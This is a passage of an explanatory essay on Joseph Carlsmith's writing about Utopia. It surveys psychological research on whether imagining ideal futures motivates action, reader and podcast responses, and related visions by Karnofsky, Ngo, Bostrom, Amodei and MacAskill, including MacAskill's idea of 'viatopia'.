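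Karnofsky thinks that detailed utopias sound dull because they lack conflict, homogeneous because everybody seems to live the same way, and alien because too much has changed at once. He tested this on a summary of *Walden Two*, B. F. Skinner's novel about a planned community. Almost every sentence described an improvement, such as a four-hour working day, yet he couldn't help picturing fake smiles and half-hearted tennis. Abstract descriptions avoid this problem but are hard to picture, so they don't move people much. This is close to Carlsmith's dilemma about concrete and sublime Utopias, and it gives a practical reason for his advice, since each added detail gives somebody a reason to reject the vision. Carlsmith's warning against judging a society by how appealing its description sounds also applies here. Karnofsky says that a description of today's world might have sounded horrible to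 most people a thousand years ago.

Psychologists have also asked whether imagining an ideal future makes people act on it. In *Functions of Utopia*, Fernando, Burden and colleagues (2018) ran an experiment with 201 Americans. Some described their ideal society before answering a questionnaire, and the rest only answered the questionnaire. The first group was more willing to act for social change, such as by volunteering or donating, with a mean of 4.76 on a seven-point scale against 4.34. They were also less satisfied with their society (2.61 against 3.18), but no more inclined to escape into daydreams. This partly supports the charge that utopian thinking breeds discontent, though dissatisfaction with one's society is not the same as greed and may be reasonable.

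In another experiment, with 197 people, Fernando and colleagues had the comparison groups write too, about either an ordinary day or their present society. Imagining a utopia still made people more willing to act, but not when they described their present society before the ideal one. The researchers measured only what people said they would do, and the samples were rather small for effects of this size.

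Fantasies about one's own life seem to have the opposite effect. Kappes and Oettingen (2011), in *Positive fantasies about idealized futures sap energy*, asked 164 female students to imagine themselves in beautiful high-heeled shoes. Systolic blood pressure fell slightly, by about 1.7 points, in the students who went on fantasising about how wonderful they looked, which is a sign of lower energy. It hardly changed in those who went on to question the fantasy. In another experiment, students imagined the coming week either going perfectly or in whatever way came to mind. Those who imagined a perfect week felt less energetic right afterwards (2.27 against 3.00 on a five-point scale) and reported accomplishing less a week later. Only 40 students completed that experiment, and the difference in accomplishment was only just statistically significant. Kappes and Oettingen explain that people who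 fantasise enjoy success in advance, so they don't notice how much effort it would take.

Both sets of findings may be right. People can enjoy a perfect week just by imagining it, but imagining a perfect society is likely to remind them that they don't live in one. Fernando and colleagues suggest that this contrast between the imagined society and the real one motivates people. They took the idea from research on "mental contrasting", in which people picture a goal and then the obstacles to it. However, FORRT's *Mental contrasting instigates goal pursuit by linking obstacles of reality*, an entry in a database of replications, records that Milyavskaya and colleagues (2026) failed to reproduce a key result from a related 2012 paper by Kappes and others. Milyavskaya's team expected mental contrasting to affect people with low hopes of success, but found no effect. This weakens Fernando and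 colleagues' explanation, but the replication didn't test the 2011 experiments on fantasy.

A more direct test of utopian thinking also gave mixed results. In *The Future Will Be Green, or Not at All*, Daysh, Thomas and colleagues (2024) asked Americans to imagine a future in which people had dealt with climate change, or one in which they hadn't. In the first study, with 413 people, imagining the good future raised intentions to take climate action. In the second, with 440 people and preregistered predictions, it had no overall effect. Imagining the good future made people more hopeful, which was associated with stronger intentions, but also less afraid, which was associated with weaker ones. Intentions averaged 3.62 out of 7 among people who imagined the good future, below the 3.93 among those who thought about the present state of the climate. This finding is awkward for anyone who wants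 to use Utopia to get people to work on existential risk, because fear may already be part of what motivates them.

The kind of utopia matters too. In *Greens or space invaders*, Fernando, O'Brien and colleagues compared an ecological city, with clean energy and just enough for everyone, with a high-technology city where robots met almost every need. The more people liked the green city, the more they wanted to change society and the more likely they were to give part of a one-dollar bonus to an environmental charity. Liking the high-technology city was linked to neither. A second study, with 288 people, suggested a reason. Participants thought ordinary citizens could help bring about the green city but saw much less of a role for themselves in the high-technology one.

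The result may not apply to Carlsmith's Utopia, because the high-technology city was a concrete Utopia of material plenty, closer to the pile of pizza than to anything he hopes for. But his Utopia also depends on science that few people will ever work on, and it is much further in the future. Readers who accept his picture of the stakes could easily admire his Utopia and do nothing, unless someone also tells them how they can help protect it.

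## How was the essay received, and how does it compare with other hopeful writing?

Readers of the Effective Altruism Forum liked Carlsmith's essay but discussed it little. It received 86 points, the Forum's tally of readers' votes, and only a handful of comments, according to *Flourishing futures*, the Forum's topic page on good long-term futures. A 2022 announcement of a worldbuilding contest with $100,000 in prizes, listed on the same page, received 87 points and 55 comments.

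No critic or academic philosopher seems to have published a sustained reply to the essay. In *What sort of post-superintelligence society should we aim for?*, MacAskill (2026) lists the few attempts he knows of to describe a good future after superintelligence (AI that far exceeds the best humans at everything). The list includes Bostrom's *Letter from Utopia* but not Carlsmith's essay.

### Comments and interviews

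One Forum reader found the essay's last paragraph motivating, saying that people need a positive vision of what they are working for. The reader recommended Archipelago, the blogger Scott Alexander's idea of a world where people form communities on their own islands and are always free to leave. The reader joked that Archipelago was probably only one level above a house made of "banana pizza", but thought it could be a great first step.

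Another reader proposed the "long reflection" as a more modest goal than Utopia. During this period, humanity, safe from disaster, would work out what a good future looks like before committing to one. The reader hoped that safe AI systems, probably with narrow abilities, could then help people build Utopia.

A third asked whether "personal universes", in which each person gets a separate simulated world, would remove some of the frictions that Carlsmith expects in any real Utopia. Carlsmith answered that he hadn't thought much about the idea, but expected that people would still have to work out how to share resources. Simulated worlds need computers and energy, so people could still quarrel over how much each world got.

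Carlsmith said more about Utopia in four podcast interviews. The first, a three-hour conversation with Gus Docker for the Utilitarian Podcast in July 2021, also covered consciousness and the computing power of the brain.

About two weeks later, on Clearer Thinking, Greenberg said that a picture of utopia could give humanity a shared goal, and regretted that almost all science fiction is about dystopias. Carlsmith was less worried. He suggested that writers often use utopias and dystopias to comment on the politics of their own day, by imagining an ideology fulfilled or exaggerating a present danger, which may be why their utopias appeal to so few people. He described building Utopia as a "giant generational project" that people today should not attempt or expect to complete.

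Carlsmith also discussed whether it is good to create more happy people, a question the essay sets aside. Many people think it's good to make existing people happy but neutral to create happy people, and Carlsmith disagrees. He imagines someone giving up a nice walk in the park to create him, and feels intense gratitude towards that person. Since he wouldn't want that person to be neutral about creating him, he thinks he shouldn't be neutral about creating other happy people.

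In August 2022, Carlsmith spoke with Dwarkesh Patel on the Dwarkesh Podcast episode *Utopia, AI, & Infinite Ethics*. He said Utopia mattered because he thought it was "just actually possible". According to the episode's chapter list, they spent about 22 of the 91 minutes on better futures and Utopia, and about as long on infinite ethics, the study of how to act if our choices could affect infinitely many people.

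The fourth interview is the Foresight Institute's *On Infinite Ethics, Utopia, and AI* (2024), which Carlsmith lists among his talks under September 2023. According to the institute's summary, he discussed the vulnerability of hoping for something extraordinary and unprecedented, but still considered such hope essential. He barely mentions this vulnerability in the essay. People who hope for Utopia may come to care about it enormously, so they could be far more disappointed than people who hope for a slightly better world.

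### Existential hope

The Foresight Institute, a non-profit founded to support the beneficial development of powerful technologies, interviewed Carlsmith for its Existential Hope project. The philosophers Owen Cotton-Barratt and Toby Ord introduced the term "existential hope" in a 2015 report, *Existential risk and existential hope*, as a counterpart to existential risk. They borrowed J. R. R. Tolkien's word "eucatastrophe", a sudden turn for the better in a story, and defined an existential eucatastrophe as an event after which the expected value of the future is much higher than before. Existential hope is the chance of such an event. The expected value is the sum of the values of all possible futures, each multiplied by its probability.

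Suppose, for example, that the future will be worth 100 units if humanity survives the next century and nothing if it doesn't. If the chance of survival is 20 per cent, the expected value is 20 units. If governments sign a treaty that raises the chance to 80 per cent, the expected value rises to 80 units. The treaty is then an existential eucatastrophe, even though nobody's life is better that day.

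Existential hope therefore covers much more than Utopia, and a lucky escape from danger can count as much as a great discovery. Carlsmith's essay is about the 100 in this example, the value of the future that survival makes possible, and doesn't discuss what might raise the 20 per cent.

The Foresight Institute says it created the project to collect positive and possible scenarios, so that more people commit to a brighter future, and to map the main developments and challenges on the way there. Each podcast episode comes with a piece of art it inspired. Carlsmith shares the project's hope, but he is an odd contributor to a collection of scenarios, because he thinks any scenario people can now picture is likely to be too small.

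### How much detail, and for what purpose?

Karnofsky's *Visualizing Utopia*, published in December 2021, has almost exactly the same aim as Carlsmith's essay. Karnofsky hopes to convince readers that a glorious future is possible, so that they see losing it as a special kind of tragedy. But he gives much more detail than Carlsmith, and he offers a range of pictures rather than committing to one.

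At the conservative end, the world is exactly as it is now except that cancer doesn't exist. Readers can also remove other things they think are plainly bad, such as hunger or racism. In Karnofsky's survey, single features such as "no one goes hungry" and the absence of violent conflict scored at least 4.5 out of 5, well above any full description of a utopia, which suggests that this approach works. At the radical end, everyone feels the greatest possible pleasure all the time, which he expects many readers to regard as a dystopia.

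Between these ends, Karnofsky describes a world in which nobody has to work for food or medical care, and many people make art, games or scientific discoveries. One artwork puts its audience through the first fifty years of a fictional person's life, including a long marriage and a painful divorce. The person then walks into a bar and hears a band playing a song that perfectly fits the moment. People in this world call the whole experience a "song". They still compete, envy one another and worry about their careers. In a slightly more radical version, meditation and similar practices have made nearly everyone calmer and less jealous, and he admits that this already makes the world sound duller.

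Karnofsky's last utopia lets people choose among the four worlds he has already described. Each citizen starts in a waiting room with a door to each world, and picks a way of reconsidering later. Some always remember that they can leave by silently reciting a pass code, while others forget but return to the waiting room after ten years. Anyone can add another door. Karnofsky finds this arrangement fairly satisfying, although none of the four worlds satisfies him alone.

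Carlsmith could like the waiting room and still doubt that it would lead people to the best futures. An ape choosing between doors would probably take the one with the bananas. Letting people try a world before they judge it helps, but they would first have to choose to enter an unfamiliar one. The four worlds also need resources, so the citizens would still face the problem Carlsmith raised about personal universes.

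The AI researcher Richard Ngo gave even more detail a year before Carlsmith, in *Characterising utopia* (2020). He lists ways in which individual lives, relationships and humanity as a whole could improve, but doesn't combine them into one society. He thinks grand narratives are more seductive than lists but also more likely to miss the point entirely. He separately lists changes he isn't sure about, such as giving up privacy or merging minds. He hopes a clearer vision will motivate people to work on the problems in the way.

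Ngo complains that writers who favour enhancement think mostly about making individuals happier, cleverer and longer-lived, although most people say that their relationships give their lives meaning. Carlsmith mentions relationships and communities, but his main example is what happens in one person's mind. This matters because some of the best moments of people's lives come from beating others, as when a runner wins a race, and not everybody can win however much minds improve. Ngo suggests encouraging people to compare themselves with others in the groups they care about most, and making sure that nobody is always at the bottom. Anyone who extrapolates from life's best moments has to think about societies as well as minds to work out which of those moments everyone could have at once.

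Bostrom's letter is an invitation to Utopia, but in *Deep Utopia* (2024) he examines how life there could still have meaning once human effort is no longer needed for work, survival or progress. Carlsmith's essay hardly touches on this problem. He expects Utopia to have frictions, but having problems to solve wouldn't by itself give people a purpose if machines could solve them better. Some of the moments people now value most, such as finishing something difficult that others needed, might become rarer.

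Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, where Carlsmith now works, writes about a much nearer future in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024). He describes what powerful AI might achieve in its first five to ten years, including cures for most diseases, better mental health and rapid growth in poor countries. He thinks people need hope as well as fear to motivate them. In January 2026 he published a companion essay on the risks. His predictions are far easier to test than Carlsmith's claims, since people will be able to check whether the cures arrived, but the future he describes is also closer to the present with its problems fixed. MacAskill says that such lists of benefits are far from a complete positive vision, because advanced AI would transform society as well as making people richer and healthier.

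UtopiaBench, a competition proposed on the discussion site LessWrong, would rank descriptions of the future by how good, specific and plausible they are. It would compare them in pairs and rate them from the results, as chess players are rated from their games. In the first version, an AI model supplies scores alongside human voters. The proposer argues that describing a future can help bring it about, much as AI companies can raise so much money only because investors expect AI to change the world. *Machines of Loving Grace* ranked first early on, which the proposer took as a sign that neither the entries nor the AI's voting was very good yet.

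Carlsmith's essay would do badly in this competition because it isn't specific. But adding detail makes a vision less plausible. If a scenario contains ten independent details, each with an 80 per cent chance of being right, the chance that all ten are right is only about 11 per cent. The proposer accepts that few visions will do well on all three measures. Some commenters wanted stricter requirements, and one thought a vision should count only if it at least tries to explain how people made AI safe and prevented a small group from seizing power. Another replied that learning that one plausible future is better than another is already valuable, because people can work out how to get there later.

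Carlsmith's essay fits that reply better than it fits the demand for a route. He argues that Utopia is possible but doesn't say how to reach it, and he describes how good experience could be but leaves the institutions for later. But the essay offers little of what the commenter values in visions. Carlsmith says that a profoundly good future is better than a repaired present, but he doesn't help readers judge which of two repaired presents is more likely to lead there.

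### If the choice cannot wait

Carlsmith leaves the design of Utopia to a wiser and safer species, which assumes that humanity will have time to become one. MacAskill thinks that the transition to superintelligence has begun and could change the world as much as human evolution did. People will soon have to decide, for example, whether to speed up AI to cure diseases or slow it down to gain wisdom and security. He fears that if they have no positive vision by then, markets and rivalry between states will determine the outcome. Someone who puts off thinking about the details until humanity is ready might then find that others have already made the important choices.

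This is a strong argument, and it weakens a popular alternative to planning. Karnofsky would rather people reach utopia through many small experiments than design it. He points out that much about the present would horrify someone from 300 years ago, but that someone who lived through the changes one at a time might not mind them. If AI packed 300 years of change into ten, though, people would have far less time to get used to each change, and little chance to notice a bad one and reverse it.

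Carlsmith could reply that if people today are too ignorant to design Utopia, a deadline gives them a reason to seek more time or avoid irreversible commitments, but it doesn't improve their designs. MacAskill largely agrees. He expects that any utopia designed today would look abhorrent to more enlightened descendants, so he proposes aiming for a waystation, which he calls "viatopia" (*Viatopia*, Forethought, 2026). He compares it to the higher ground that lost travellers head for when they don't yet know where they should go.

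MacAskill defines viatopia as a society whose expected value is at least half that of a guaranteed best feasible outcome. He had earlier estimated that the future, if humanity survives this century, has an expected value of 5 to 10 per cent of that outcome, so reaching viatopia would multiply the expected value by at least five. Cotton-Barratt and Ord would presumably count that as an existential eucatastrophe. A viatopia might have material abundance, scientific knowledge, very little risk of catastrophe and ways of letting better arguments win over time. The long reflection, which a Forum reader recommended to Carlsmith in 2021, is one kind of viatopia, and MacAskill says that he and Ord had promoted it too.

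Commenters on MacAskill's essay doubted that a waystation is much easier to identify than utopia. David Mathers asked why people who are bad at describing utopia should be any better at describing viatopia. They probably are better at some of it, because people with very different ideals can agree that a nuclear war would be a disaster. But Wei Dai pointed out that people disagree strongly about which arguments are better, so they will also disagree about whether a society is good at letting the better ones win. He doubted that most people have the ability or philosophical training to reflect well on their values, and expected AI to make this worse or help too little. Tristan Katz objected to talk of a positive vision for such a dangerous transition, and thought the priority should be to delay it until people can make it safe.

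Carlsmith's advice is compatible with delay, which would help with most of these difficulties. The advice is less useful when people can neither put off a decision nor reverse it. Governments could grant claims to resources in space for thirty years and then reconsider them. But if a company creates a billion digital minds that can feel, nobody can reverse that without ending their lives. Whoever decides whether to create them has to judge in advance what their lives would be like and whether those lives would be good. A basic sense of what is at stake is not enough to make that judgment, and the specific pictures that Carlsmith distrusts may be the best guide people have.
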